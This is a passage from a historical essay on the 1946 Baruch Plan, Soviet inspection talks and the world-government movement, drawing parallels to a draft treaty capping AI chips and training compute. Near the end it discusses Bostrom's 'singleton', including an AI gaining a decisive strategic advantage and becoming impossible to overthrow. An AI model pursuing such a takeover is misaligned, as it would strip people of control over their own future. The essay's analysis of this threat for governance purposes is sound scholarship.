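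The Soviet Union would have been better off at the stage in the third row, when it would have gained trained engineers and perhaps a plant on its own territory. But it would first have had to get through the stage in the second row. The consultants had told Washington that the United States would be in a favourable position at every point during the transition, an argument likely to win over senators but put Stalin off.

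Henry Wallace made this objection in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. He thought that the Soviets held only two cards, the secrecy of their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that the American plan made them play both at the start. In his view, they would get American knowledge only later, if the United States decided that they had been "good boys". He wanted a single treaty that fixed every step and its date in advance. He also dismissed the veto as irrelevant, for much the same reason as Acheson. Baruch replied angrily that Wallace had misread the plan, because the treaty itself would settle the stages and no American official could hold them up at will. Baruch's correction was fair, but it did not answer Wallace's complaint that the Soviets had to give up their secrets first.

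Reversing the order would not have solved the problem. The Soviet counterproposal required countries to destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, so the United States would have made its largest sacrifice before anyone could check on the Soviet project. A fairer second row would have matched the Soviet survey with an American step of similar weight. Bush and Groves had already proposed such a step, in which the United States would stop assembling bombs and let inspectors see its bars of fissile material. Baruch's plan delayed any halt in bomb-making until the controls were working.

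### A treaty for AI chips

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence have drafted treaties on similar lines. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. Its drafters, who say they are not experts in international law, offer it as an illustration. They cite the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, as precedents. Summerscales describes the IAEA as a weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority, so the draft draws on the 1946 proposals mostly indirectly.

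The draft would control computer chips instead of uranium. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go into a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. A new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor those facilities and the factories that make the chips. Countries would have to ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or using more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. They would have to report training runs above 10²² in advance, and the agency could pause them. Smaller runs would need no approval, like the work with radioactive tracers on the consultants' safe list.

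The drafters also adopted the idea of making the act illegal regardless of motive. They would treat any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the company said it was doing.

Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that could legally escape monitoring, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. They would need about two years of continuous work to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but only about 73 days to reach the limit for further training. Combining several such groups would shorten that warning time, and better training methods would get more out of the same number of operations. The drafters therefore want governments to restrict research on improved AI methods, including ways of training a model on scattered computers. Barnard and colleagues believed that any attempt to suppress scientific curiosity would fail and drive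 the work underground, and their plan left nearly all research open to countries and companies.

The two schemes differ most over who holds the sensitive capability. Under the 1946 plan, the Authority would have owned the plants and done the dangerous work itself. Under the draft in If Anyone Builds It, nobody would hold the capability. Countries and companies would keep their chips and use them under supervision, while the agency monitored and inspected them and improved its methods. It could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but it would mainly be a police force. The consultants would have asked how it could keep up with a field in which it did no advanced work of its own.

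The draft is closer to Baruch's position on punishment. The agency's executive council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and no country would have a veto. A simple majority could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Any party could also act alone to sabotage, seize or destroy another country's AI hardware if it had credible evidence of a serious violation, though normally only after trying measures such as sanctions. Acheson's objection applies here too, since a clause permitting an attack on the United States or China does not make anyone willing to carry one out.

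The draft treaty would require each country to gather its chips into a few facilities, but its articles on chips do not require them to be spread evenly between countries. If the treaty collapsed, the country with the most chips could take them back and start ahead of everyone else.

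## Negotiating inspection with the Soviet Union

By 1946 both governments had agreed in principle to put atomic energy under international control, so most of the argument in UNAEC was about inspection. The delegates had to decide who would inspect, whether inspection would begin before or after the United States destroyed its bombs, and whether a great power could veto penalties for violations. The Commission's twelve members, the eleven countries on the Security Council and Canada, argued for two years without settling any of these questions.

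### The Gromyko Plan

On 19 June 1946 Gromyko proposed a treaty in which every country would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months. Violations would count as a crime against humanity, but each country would punish offenders under its own laws. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also wanted two United Nations committees, one to organise the exchange of atomic information and the other to see that countries kept the treaty. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto applied. Countries would keep their own mines and plants.

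Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so in practice it would have disarmed in exchange for other countries' promises not to build them. American officials would not give up their deterrent against Soviet troops in Europe without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *International Control*.

Baruch's sequence had the opposite fault, since it required the Soviets to open up to inspection first. The first detailed attack on his plan in the Soviet press, in the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda*, focused on this requirement. In July, soon after the talks began, the American armed forces exploded two of their roughly nine atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on ships.

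Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, report that the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept the Gromyko Plan. It proposed the plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. But governments often open with a bid they expect the other side to refuse, and the Soviet position did change.

### Molotov's autumn

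By October the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any kind of checking. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the delegation, complained to Molotov and Beria about its "passive defense" and urged a more active line. The historian David Holloway recounts this in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, his Wilson Center introduction to cables from Stalin's files.

Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov proposed a general reduction of arms at the General Assembly, with a ban on atomic weapons as the most important part. He condemned Baruch's plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" might appear on the other side.

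American delegates replied that Molotov had left out international control, so on 7 November he asked Stalin to let him add a permanent system of control, with "special inspection bodies", inside the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. He commented only that atomic energy should be inspected separately from other arms reductions, because atomic inspection would be permanent and the other inspection temporary.

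This was a real concession, since the Soviet government now publicly accepted inspectors. But it put them under the Security Council, where it could veto any action on their findings, and did not specify where they could go. The two sides still agreed on general language, and on 14 December the members of the United Nations unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing arms, based on an American draft with most of Molotov's changes.

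### The vote of 30 December

On 5 December, Baruch asked the Commission to adopt his own principles, including an end to the veto over punishments, without waiting to learn what Molotov's inspection bodies might do in practice. He wanted the principles included in the report the Commission owed the Security Council by the end of the year.

The Commission met at Lake Success on 30 December. Poland suggested several ways of reaching a unanimous agreement, which the Australian Delegation regarded as stalling. Australia suggested that the Soviet Union and Poland might abstain and list the passages they objected to. The United States pressed for a vote that afternoon. It had a reason to hurry, because three supporters of the report (Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands) were about to leave the Commission as their Security Council terms ended. The report passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet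 Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto.

The accounts that place this vote in the Security Council, or date it to 31 December, have probably confused it with the Commission's chairman sending the report to the Council in a letter of that date. The letter is on the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), at which the Council was still discussing the report on 14 February. The Council did not adopt the report, and in March it instead asked the Commission for another one.

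### Periodic inspection and the deadlock of 1948

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko finally explained what Soviet inspection would involve. An international commission, again within the framework of the Security Council, would periodically send inspectors to mines and atomic plants. They could check the accounts and stocks, and carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation. Governments would go on owning and running the plants.

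Most UNAEC members found the Soviet offer inadequate. They agreed with the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants that occasional visits could not show what a government meant to do with its uranium, and they doubted that inspectors would find a secret plant. These objections were serious, but the offer looks better in hindsight because IAEA inspectors have since worked in much the same way.

The Commission declared an impasse in its third report. The Security Council took up the report on 22 June 1948 (provisional agenda, UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting*, 1948), and the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution to approve the majority's plan. According to a record published by the United Nations, the Soviet delegate told the Council that the Commission had been assigned to prepare a ban on atomic weapons as well as a system of control.

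That autumn the Soviet Union dropped its demand that a ban on atomic weapons come before control of atomic energy, and proposed separate treaties on each that would take effect at the same time. The two sides still disagreed about how much control there would be. The British and Americans favoured quotas on each country's atomic production, but a Soviet directive of November 1948, in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, rejected quotas without a ban on the weapons.

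### Why Stalin refused

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was "certain that Stalin would not have given up" his own bomb, and thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. This is the most direct testimony available, but Gromyko was an old man recalling decisions he had not made.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race. He expected to catch up, or to compensate with a larger army, and he regarded scientific exchange as a way to extract information from the Americans. Holloway adds that he wanted to deprive the United States of any political gain from its monopoly. That would explain why he took such care over a negotiation he had little hope of concluding. A reasonable counter-proposal made the American plan look like an attempt to dominate, and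 his physicists could keep working in the meantime.

He also feared what inspectors might find. They could have shown the Americans where to bomb, and their presence might have weakened his control of a closed society. United Nations inspectors did not seem neutral to the Soviet government either, because most UN members sided with the United States. Skobeltsyn thought that any controlling body would be "in reality, probably… American".

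Better-designed inspections might have reduced the Soviet fear of exposure, and a more balanced inspectorate might have reduced Soviet distrust of the majority at the United Nations. Neither would have helped much if Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans did. Historians generally think he was, though they have had access to much less of the Soviet record than of the American one.

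### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a model to argue that states rarely agree not to arm, even though doing so would save both sides money, because each fears that inspectors would also learn things that would help the other side in a war. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this insufficient, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could admit as many inspectors as it took.

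In the model, one state can try to arm in secret, and a second state can respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. The second state can also offer the first a better settlement of their disputes in return for not arming. The first state will keep such a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs k in each period and has a probability λ of succeeding, and G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The left-hand side is the most a state could lose in rewards by cheating. S is the total that the deal saves the two states, and τ is the probability that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. Success also exposes a programme, so λ appears on this side too. δ is a number below one that makes future gains count for less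 than present ones.

With the invented values k = 10, λ = 0.2, δ = 0.9, S = 36 and G = 210, the temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.2 × 210 − 10, or about 28, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 0.82. Inspectors would have to catch about four out of five unfinished programmes in each period. If G fell to 150, the required detection rate would drop to about 0.41. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred bombs to need less inspection than a ban, since one secret bomb matters far more when nobody else has any.

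This first condition is the transparency requirement. The second, the security requirement, is that the inspecting state must still prefer keeping the deal to using what it has learned to attack. More openness makes cheating easier to detect but an attack more tempting, so a deal is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both requirements. If the inspecting state can already see enough with its own spies or satellites, no inspectors are needed.

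Coe and Vaynman apply the model to several negotiations, which the table summarises.

| Negotiation | Could outsiders detect cheating without inspectors? | What inspectors might have exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, between the world wars | Yes, because ships took years to build, mostly in the open | Nothing, as the treaties did not need inspectors | Treaties signed |
| Air and land forces, between the world wars | No, because civilian factories and trained men could switch to war quickly | How little the British had in their stores | No treaty |
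| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | How Saddam Hussein protected himself from a coup | No agreement, and war in 2003 |
| American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because the launchers were mobile | Details of other weapons | No treaty |
| The same missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, because inspectors had narrower access | Treaty signed in 1987 |

The missile talks are especially useful because the inspection proposals changed while the weapons stayed the same. The Americans first demanded access to any relevant site at any time, then realised that they could not accept such access on their own territory. They later proposed to monitor a single production plant with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet leadership also decided that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspection.

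### Applying the model to 1946

American intelligence on the Soviet project was too poor to detect cheating from outside, and a first Soviet bomb would have changed the balance of power enormously. The United States therefore needed very thorough inspection before it could trust a ban.

Such inspection would have been dangerous for the Soviet Union. Inspectors would have shown American war planners which atomic plants to bomb, and they would have been looking into a project run by Beria, the head of the secret police. Iraq faced a similar problem because the office that hid its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA did place agents in inspection teams there, which shows that the Soviet worry was reasonable.

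The United States had secrets to protect too. Inspectors would have discovered how few bombs it had in 1946 and how few aircraft could carry them. If the Soviet government had known the American total, it might have become much bolder in Europe. The British had faced the same difficulty in the early 1930s, when the Admiralty opposed inspection because it relied on foreigners not knowing how low its stocks had fallen.

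A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a country was complying could in principle avoid the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust the inspectorate, and Skobeltsyn's remark suggests that the Soviet government would not have trusted it.

In the model, the reward for restraint starts at once and stops if the other side detects cheating. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union's main reward, the elimination of American bombs, would have come last. Threatening to withhold such a distant and uncertain reward would have done little to discourage cheating in the early years, when the Soviet project most needed time.

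The model correctly predicts no deal, but so does a simpler account in which Stalin just wanted a bomb. He began his programme before anybody had proposed inspecting it, so fear of inspectors cannot be why he started. In the model, weapons matter only because they strengthen a state's hand in war and bargaining, and any state would give them up if it could do so safely for a good enough settlement. But Stalin may also have wanted the bomb for prestige, or because he expected any settlement with the Americans to collapse. The cables in his files show what he would let Molotov offer, but not whether he would have accepted inspection that posed no military risk.

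### Whether the American offer was sincere

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the Baruch Plan as an attempt to prevent an arms race and eliminate the bomb, with the United States giving up its whole stockpile once no other country could build a bomb. Historians including Melvyn Leffler and David Painter have questioned whether the plan was a genuine effort at cooperation. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy.

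There is good evidence that the plan was sincere at first. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants believed that their scheme could work, and it would have put atomic plants on Soviet soil. Truman also committed himself publicly to international control in 1945, before getting anything in return. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks that this weakened his bargaining position, and a government that planned only to embarrass its rival would probably have been more careful.

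The case that the administration was sincere is weaker by the middle of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it had by then given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch and his team would support international control only if the United States did not have to make substantial compromises, and they took care that the Soviet Union would be blamed if the talks failed. Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise on it, even though Acheson and other critics thought the veto hardly mattered.

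The two readings are easier to reconcile if sincerity means that the United States would have carried out its plan had Stalin accepted every condition. It probably would have tried, though the Senate might have stopped it. But the Americans were unwilling to make any of their own sacrifices earlier to win Soviet agreement. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell credited the plan with considerable generosity but thought that Congress had insisted on clauses that the Russians were known to find unacceptable, and he seems right on both points.

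### Whether better terms could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the negotiations "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin was committed to his bomb, and many American officials thought they needed theirs to defend Europe. The two governments also quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran, and any inspection strict enough for Washington would have seemed a mortal threat to Moscow. In Zaidi and Dafoe's view, success would have required more than clearer thinking by the negotiators. It would have taken very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, equal military power on both sides, or leaders much more frightened of an arms race.

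Henry Wallace's complaint that the Soviets had to give up their secrets first is the best starting point for a dissent. After he made it, the Soviet position shifted three times, with no comparable American shift. Molotov accepted inspection bodies in 1946, Gromyko described their powers in 1947, and in 1948 the Soviet Union accepted that a ban on atomic weapons and the controls to enforce it could begin together. In the missile talks of the 1980s, a change in the inspections helped turn a refusal into a treaty within a few years. Nobody tried anything similar in 1947, such as matching Soviet inspections with a verified halt in American bomb production.

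A dissenter can also point out that the evidence against Stalin is thin. Much of it consists of later recollections and behaviour during negotiations that gave him little reason to act differently. If he would have refused any terms, a fairer offer would have shown this without the United States giving up much, and it would have denied him his best propaganda argument.

The weakness in this argument is that each Soviet concession left the hardest problems unsolved. The inspectors still answered to a Security Council with a veto and still had no good way of finding a secret plant. Holloway warns that Stalin's attention to the details does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin may have been improving his public case, as Skobeltsyn had advised.

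Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Jane Vaynman's new book *Enemies in Agreement*, as described by New Books Network, lends the idea some support, because she finds that leadership changes and other domestic uncertainty can make arms control possible. But when Stalin did die, in 1953, his successors went on refusing intrusive inspections of Soviet military sites until the 1980s. This is an imperfect test, because they had a large arsenal to hide by then, but it suggests that Stalin was not the only obstacle.

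Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right that no terms available in 1946 would have abolished the bomb. The dissent is more persuasive about smaller agreements. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a cap on each side's bombs would have been easier to verify than a ban, but it would have meant accepting a Soviet bomb, which no American government could have proposed while it still expected to keep its monopoly for years. The United States could more easily have offered a temporary halt to its production, open to inspection, which would have left its existing bombs in place and might have shown whether Stalin would reciprocate.

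### What an AI inspection would expose

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to limit a weapon also risk limiting something valuable. An inspector in an AI data centre would face this problem because the same chips can train a military system or run an office assistant. Counting the chips would reveal how much computing power a country had, and perhaps where to attack it. To find out what the chips were doing, the inspector might need to see the training methods, the customers' data or the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model itself, whereas a uranium surveyor could only reveal where a mine was. Checking that the AI was aligned might require the closest access. A device like the sensor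 in the missile treaty could report only the amount of computation, which would expose much less but would not show whether the AI was safe to trust.

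## Considering a world government

In the talks of the 1940s, the American and Soviet governments feared inspection because they kept armies and thought they might have to fight each other. Many Americans concluded that no agreement between armed, independent countries could remove this fear. They wanted a world government to take over the power to make war, so that no country would have an army worth spying on.

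### The argument from sovereignty

The most popular version of the case for world government, *The Anatomy of Peace* by the writer and publisher Emery Reves, predates Hiroshima. Reves traced war to a single cause, contact between groups that recognise no authority above them. He thought that such groups stopped fighting when a larger unit took over their sovereignty, and he expected the same of nations. According to The Spectator's review *The Scapegoat* (1947), the book became a great success only after 6 August 1945. Federation's *Interview with Emery Reves* (1947) reported American sales in the hundreds of thousands and editions in seventeen other countries.

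The bomb made the old argument for world government urgent. In the autumn of 1945, Albert Einstein told readers of the Atlantic Monthly that war was inevitable as long as powerful countries were sovereign, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. The following year the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays by scientists and public figures. Wofford and Daley (2014) describe the essays in *JFK, One World or None*, though they campaign for world federation and naturally favour the essays on that subject. One contributor, the radar expert Louis Ridenour, explained that there was no defence against atomic attack. Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary treaties between sovereign states could regulate or outlaw war. Szilard thought a world government was coming anyway, and asked only whether people could get one without first fighting a third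 world war.

The argument for a world government is that independent countries fight from time to time, any great power can build atomic bombs, and nothing can stop the bombs once a war begins. An atomic war will therefore happen sooner or later unless countries give up their control over armed force.

Some federalists, as supporters of world government called themselves, expected a war soon. A speaker quoted in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *World Government* said in March 1948 that a world war was inevitable unless the United States quickly led the way in turning the United Nations into a limited world government. That prediction was wrong, but the weaker claim that an atomic war would come sooner or later is harder to test. If the chance of an atomic war had been 5 per cent a year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of avoiding one until 2026 would have been only about 2 per cent.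 At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 46 per cent, so the record is compatible with a risk of that size. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, an atomic war within 300 years would be about 95 per cent likely.

The long peace therefore does not refute the argument, but the argument also depends on the yearly risk not falling as governments learn to manage their weapons, and on a world government carrying a smaller risk of its own.

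### How much power to give up

Advocates of world government disagreed about how much of it they wanted. Under the Atomic Development Authority, countries would have kept their armies, aircraft and ordinary bombs. Einstein thought this was not enough, arguing in his 1947 open letter *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* that governments would give only lip service to atomic treaties as long as they regarded atomic energy and armaments as vital to their security.

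The United World Federalists, the largest American group advocating world government, wanted one that could prevent war and do little else. Member nations would disarm, and the world government would have laws, courts and a police force to keep them disarmed. The group based this limited government on the United States Constitution, which gives the federal government certain powers and leaves the rest to the states.

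A University of Chicago committee convened by the university's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, went much further. Its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948) would have created a Federal Republic of the World, with an assembly of one delegate for every million people and a Tribune of the People to defend individuals and minorities against the government. The preamble, which Wofford and Daley reproduce, made justice a condition of peace. The new government would therefore have had to deal with poverty and inequality as well as police armies, and rich countries had much less reason to agree to this wider role.

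The table sets out the main proposals.

| Proposal | What members would hand over | Who could belong |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority, 1946 | Uranium mines and dangerous atomic plants | All countries |
| United World Federalists, 1947 | Armed forces, and the power to make war | All countries |
| Einstein's partial world government, 1947 | Enough power to keep the peace | Any country, but it could start without the Soviet Union |
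| Chicago draft, 1948 | Armed forces, and wide powers over justice and welfare | All peoples |
| Atlantic Union, 1949 | Powers that a convention would settle | Democracies in the North Atlantic Treaty |

### With or without the Soviet Union

In 1945 Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government together. He proposed giving the secret of the bomb to this government rather than to the United Nations or the Soviet Union, and he suggested that the Soviets write the first draft of its constitution because they did not have the bomb.

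By 1947 Einstein was prepared to start a world government without the Soviet Union. In his open letter to the General Assembly, he proposed that the Assembly take authority over the Security Council, that voters elect its delegates directly, and that it stay in session until a world government existed. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after sincere efforts to include it, he thought the other countries should go ahead, provided they had at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas. They should admit Soviet observers to every meeting, keep membership open on equal terms, and never act as an alliance against the countries outside. He hoped the Soviet Union would change its mind once it saw that the others were really going to form the government.

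Four leading Soviet scientists replied to Einstein that year in a Moscow magazine. In *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948), they described world government as a cover for the worldwide rule of capitalist monopolies, and said that the Soviet people had fought too hard for their independence to give it up. Einstein answered that it was odd to oppose economic anarchy so passionately while defending anarchy between states, and his committee reprinted the letter with his answer in the United States. Scientists in Stalin's Soviet Union could not publish freely on such a subject, so the letter is better evidence of the government's position than of their private opinions.

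The Soviet government had already made that position clear at the opening session of the United Nations in London, where Gromyko said that calls to revise the Charter were dangerous. In 1948 the editor of the Christian Century, an American religious magazine, explained the practical reason for this. Without a Soviet veto, an American majority in the General Assembly might vote to authorise an atomic attack on the Soviet Union.

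Other Americans preferred to leave the Soviet Union out. Members of both houses of Congress introduced *The Atlantic Union Resolution*, which concerned a federal union of the North Atlantic democracies. The advantage was that these countries already trusted one another. But Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, had already objected to a similar scheme, because a country that feared a world government was unlikely to prefer a federation of its rivals. The United World Federalists rejected the idea at their first assembly for much the same reason. Einstein's conditions would have made his partial government less threatening, but outsiders would still have seen a federation with two-thirds of the world's industry and the only atomic bombs as an alliance.

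### How many Americans agreed

Five groups merged to form the United World Federalists in Asheville, North Carolina, on 23 February 1947 (SNAC, 2016). The organisation started with about 18,000 members. By 1949 it had 45,000, each paying three dollars a year, in 720 local chapters, according to Yoder's history, *The United World Federalists*.

Two polls suggest that many more people sympathised. In 1946 Gallup found that 52 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to join in abolishing national armed forces and leaving an international police force to keep the peace, while 24 per cent were opposed. In 1948 Roper found that 63 per cent favoured the United States taking the initiative to turn the United Nations into a strong federation. Yoder only paraphrases the questions, and their exact wording matters a great deal for a subject that few people had thought through. Neither paraphrase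 mentions the Soviet Union or the possibility of other countries outvoting the United States.

Voters in Connecticut approved a federalist proposal in November 1948 by 130,548 to 11,467, or 92 per cent, but only about one in six of the state's presidential voters that day answered the question. In a 1946 survey of candidates for Congress, 53 of the 65 who replied wanted to make the United Nations a federation with majority rule, but most candidates did not reply.

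The movement for world government came closest to official success in June 1949 with House Concurrent Resolution 64. The resolution would have made it a fundamental aim of American foreign policy to strengthen the United Nations and seek "its development into a world federation, open to all nations", with "defined and limited ...". Wofford and Daley count 91 sponsors in the House, including future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, and 21 in the Senate. Yoder gives more than 100 in the House and 22 in the Senate.

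A concurrent resolution of this kind states the opinion of Congress and does not bind the president, which made it easier to sign. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs (1950) held hearings on it on 12 and 13 October 1949, less than three weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test. Congress never adopted it.

### Whether a government needs a community

The best-known critic was Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian who wrote often on foreign policy. In a 1946 essay in The Nation, quoted in Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr attacked the idea that people create a government by signing a contract. All human communities, he wrote, had "a long history of organic cohesion" before they began to change their institutions deliberately. The world had no such history, so a constitution would have nothing to rest on. He developed the point in Foreign Affairs in 1949.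 Nobody can create a government simply by decreeing it, he argued, and a government can do only a little to unite a divided people, because courts and police can deal with a few lawbreakers but not with half the population.

The federalists pointed to the thirteen quarrelling American states that formed a union in 1787. But the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. thought that Americans owed their national unity less to the Constitution than to the Civil War. Fagley, a Protestant writer on international affairs, noted that the American states had united partly out of fear of Britain, France and Spain. A world government would have no foreigners to unite against. Federalists hoped that fear of atomic war would unite nations instead, but Fagley replied that Americans feared a Soviet stockpile and Russians feared the American one, and that this kind of fear drove them apart.

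Alan Cranston, a president of the United World Federalists and later a senator, had a good answer to Niebuhr. He said people set up governments because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully, so a government of people who already agreed would be pointless. Chester Bowles, another supporter, said a world government was meant to keep Russia and America apart rather than bring them together. The political scientist K. C. Wheare gave them some support by concluding that the wish to unite for military or economic reasons matters more to a lasting federation than a common language or religion.

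But countries must still want to unite, and the Soviet Union showed no sign of wanting to. Niebuhr probably overstated how much two peoples must have in common before they can share a few laws, but he was right that neither government in the 1940s would have obeyed a world court on a question of survival. Senator Vandenberg said more bluntly that the Soviets would not agree to a world state unless they ruled it, and that neither would Americans.

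### Tyranny and civil war

Niebuhr also noticed that much of the American enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian. Sumner Welles, a former State Department official who opposed the idea, warned in 1946 that Americans might instead find themselves in a "World Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" without their traditional liberties. William Fox, a political scientist at Yale, thought it dangerous to create a single world army before people agreed on what it was for.

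Einstein said in 1945 that he feared the tyranny of a world government but feared another war more. Cord Meyer, the first president of the United World Federalists, argued that a permanent arms race would also threaten liberty, because the United States would have to control its trade and concentrate power in Washington to stay ready for war. Meyer's argument is serious, but Americans could vote out a government that went too far in preparing for war, and they might not be able to vote out a world government.

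The federalists' main safeguard was to set written limits on the government's powers. But any force strong enough to disarm the United States and the Soviet Union would be strong enough to ignore those limits. If member countries kept enough arms to resist it, they could also start a war against it or one another. Einstein wanted to forbid members to leave, and he acknowledged in 1947 that this risked civil war, according to an extract in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008). Fagley thought such a war could be as terrible as one between nations.

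Einstein accepted the risk because he expected a world government in any case. He thought that if countries did not create one by agreement, the winner of the next world war would impose one by force.

### Why the movement faded

The federalists' membership fell from about 40,000 in 1951 to 17,000 in 1956, which Yoder blames on their loss of nerve. In February 1950 witnesses from patriotic societies told a Senate committee that the organisation was subversive, and state legislatures that had endorsed world federation began to withdraw their support. The Harvard Crimson's *World Federalists Support State Bill* reported that a Marine veterans' group called the federalists traitors at a hearing in Massachusetts. The leaders responded by stressing their anti-communism and saying that communists could not join. They had at first ruled out a federation without the Soviet Union, but their assembly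 accepted one in 1951. Meyer left that year for a job at the CIA.

Yoder thinks the federalist leaders would have done better to keep attacking nationalism. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who led their organisation after 1952, agreed that it was strongest "when its message was purest". But attacks on the movement began before the leaders softened their message, and by then international politics had changed. In January 1946 Truman had told Congress that the United Nations must develop as the representative of the world "as one society". In 1950 a State Department official told a federalist meeting that the Soviet Union had never had any intention of joining a democratic world federation. War broke out in Korea that June, and a movement asking Americans to disarm alongside their enemy would have struggled whatever its message.

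The end of the monopoly also weakened the case for world government. Before 1949, federalists could describe it as a bargain in which the United States gave up a temporary advantage for permanent safety. After the Soviet test, the United States had less to offer in such a bargain and faced a greater threat. As years passed without an atomic war, it also became harder to believe that world government was the only way to prevent one.

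### Bostrom's singleton

Most federalists wanted the United States to give up its lead by agreement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how a leader might use its lead instead. The result could be what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, as long as it can solve the world's major cooperation problems and stop anyone from overthrowing it.

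Bostrom asks whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to create a singleton, and offers the American monopoly as a rough comparison. He thinks the United States may have had such an advantage after 1945, or could have obtained one. It might have built up its arsenal and attacked, or threatened to attack, any country that started an atomic programme, which is close to what Russell wanted at the time. Or it might have used its bombs to bargain for a United Nations that had no veto and held a monopoly on atomic weapons. Bostrom sees the Baruch Plan as an attempt at this gentler option. If a democracy at the end of a long war came that close to proposing a singleton, a future leader in AI might do so too, and with a bigger lead it might succeed.

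He does not claim that this is certain. He notes that human organisations seldom gamble everything they have for a chance of much more, because they are unsure what will happen, their members have to cooperate, and a takeover has serious drawbacks. He expects these factors to restrain a superintelligent AI much less than they restrain a government.

The Baruch Plan is weak evidence for his view, because the Atomic Development Authority would have fallen well short of a singleton. It would not have commanded armies or raised taxes. The United States would also have had to hand over its bombs eventually, so the plan would have ended the American lead.

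The atomic lead also did not give the United States a willing partner to bargain with. It had too few bombs in 1946 to force an agreement on Stalin, and a larger arsenal might have frightened him without making him more willing to trust a world body. In *Arms Can Bring No Security* (March 1950), Einstein called national security through armaments an illusion, and thought that having the bomb first had encouraged Americans to believe in it.

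Bostrom could reply that the 1940s show what one cautious government did with a small lead, and that a bolder government or a larger lead might produce a different result. This is a fair point and the main reason to take his argument seriously, even though the comparison is loose. An AI lead might differ from the atomic monopoly in a way that bears on Niebuhr's objection. A world government in 1946 would have needed soldiers, inspectors and officials in every country to obey it, and they would not have done so for long without some sense of belonging to the same community. A government that could use aligned AI to detect violations and enforce its orders would need far fewer willing people. It might therefore last without that sense of community, which would make the fear of tyranny much harder to answer than it was for the federalists.

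## Considering a preventive war

Einstein thought that if countries did not form a world government by agreement, the winner of the next world war would impose one. Some people asked whether the United States should fight that war while it had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not.

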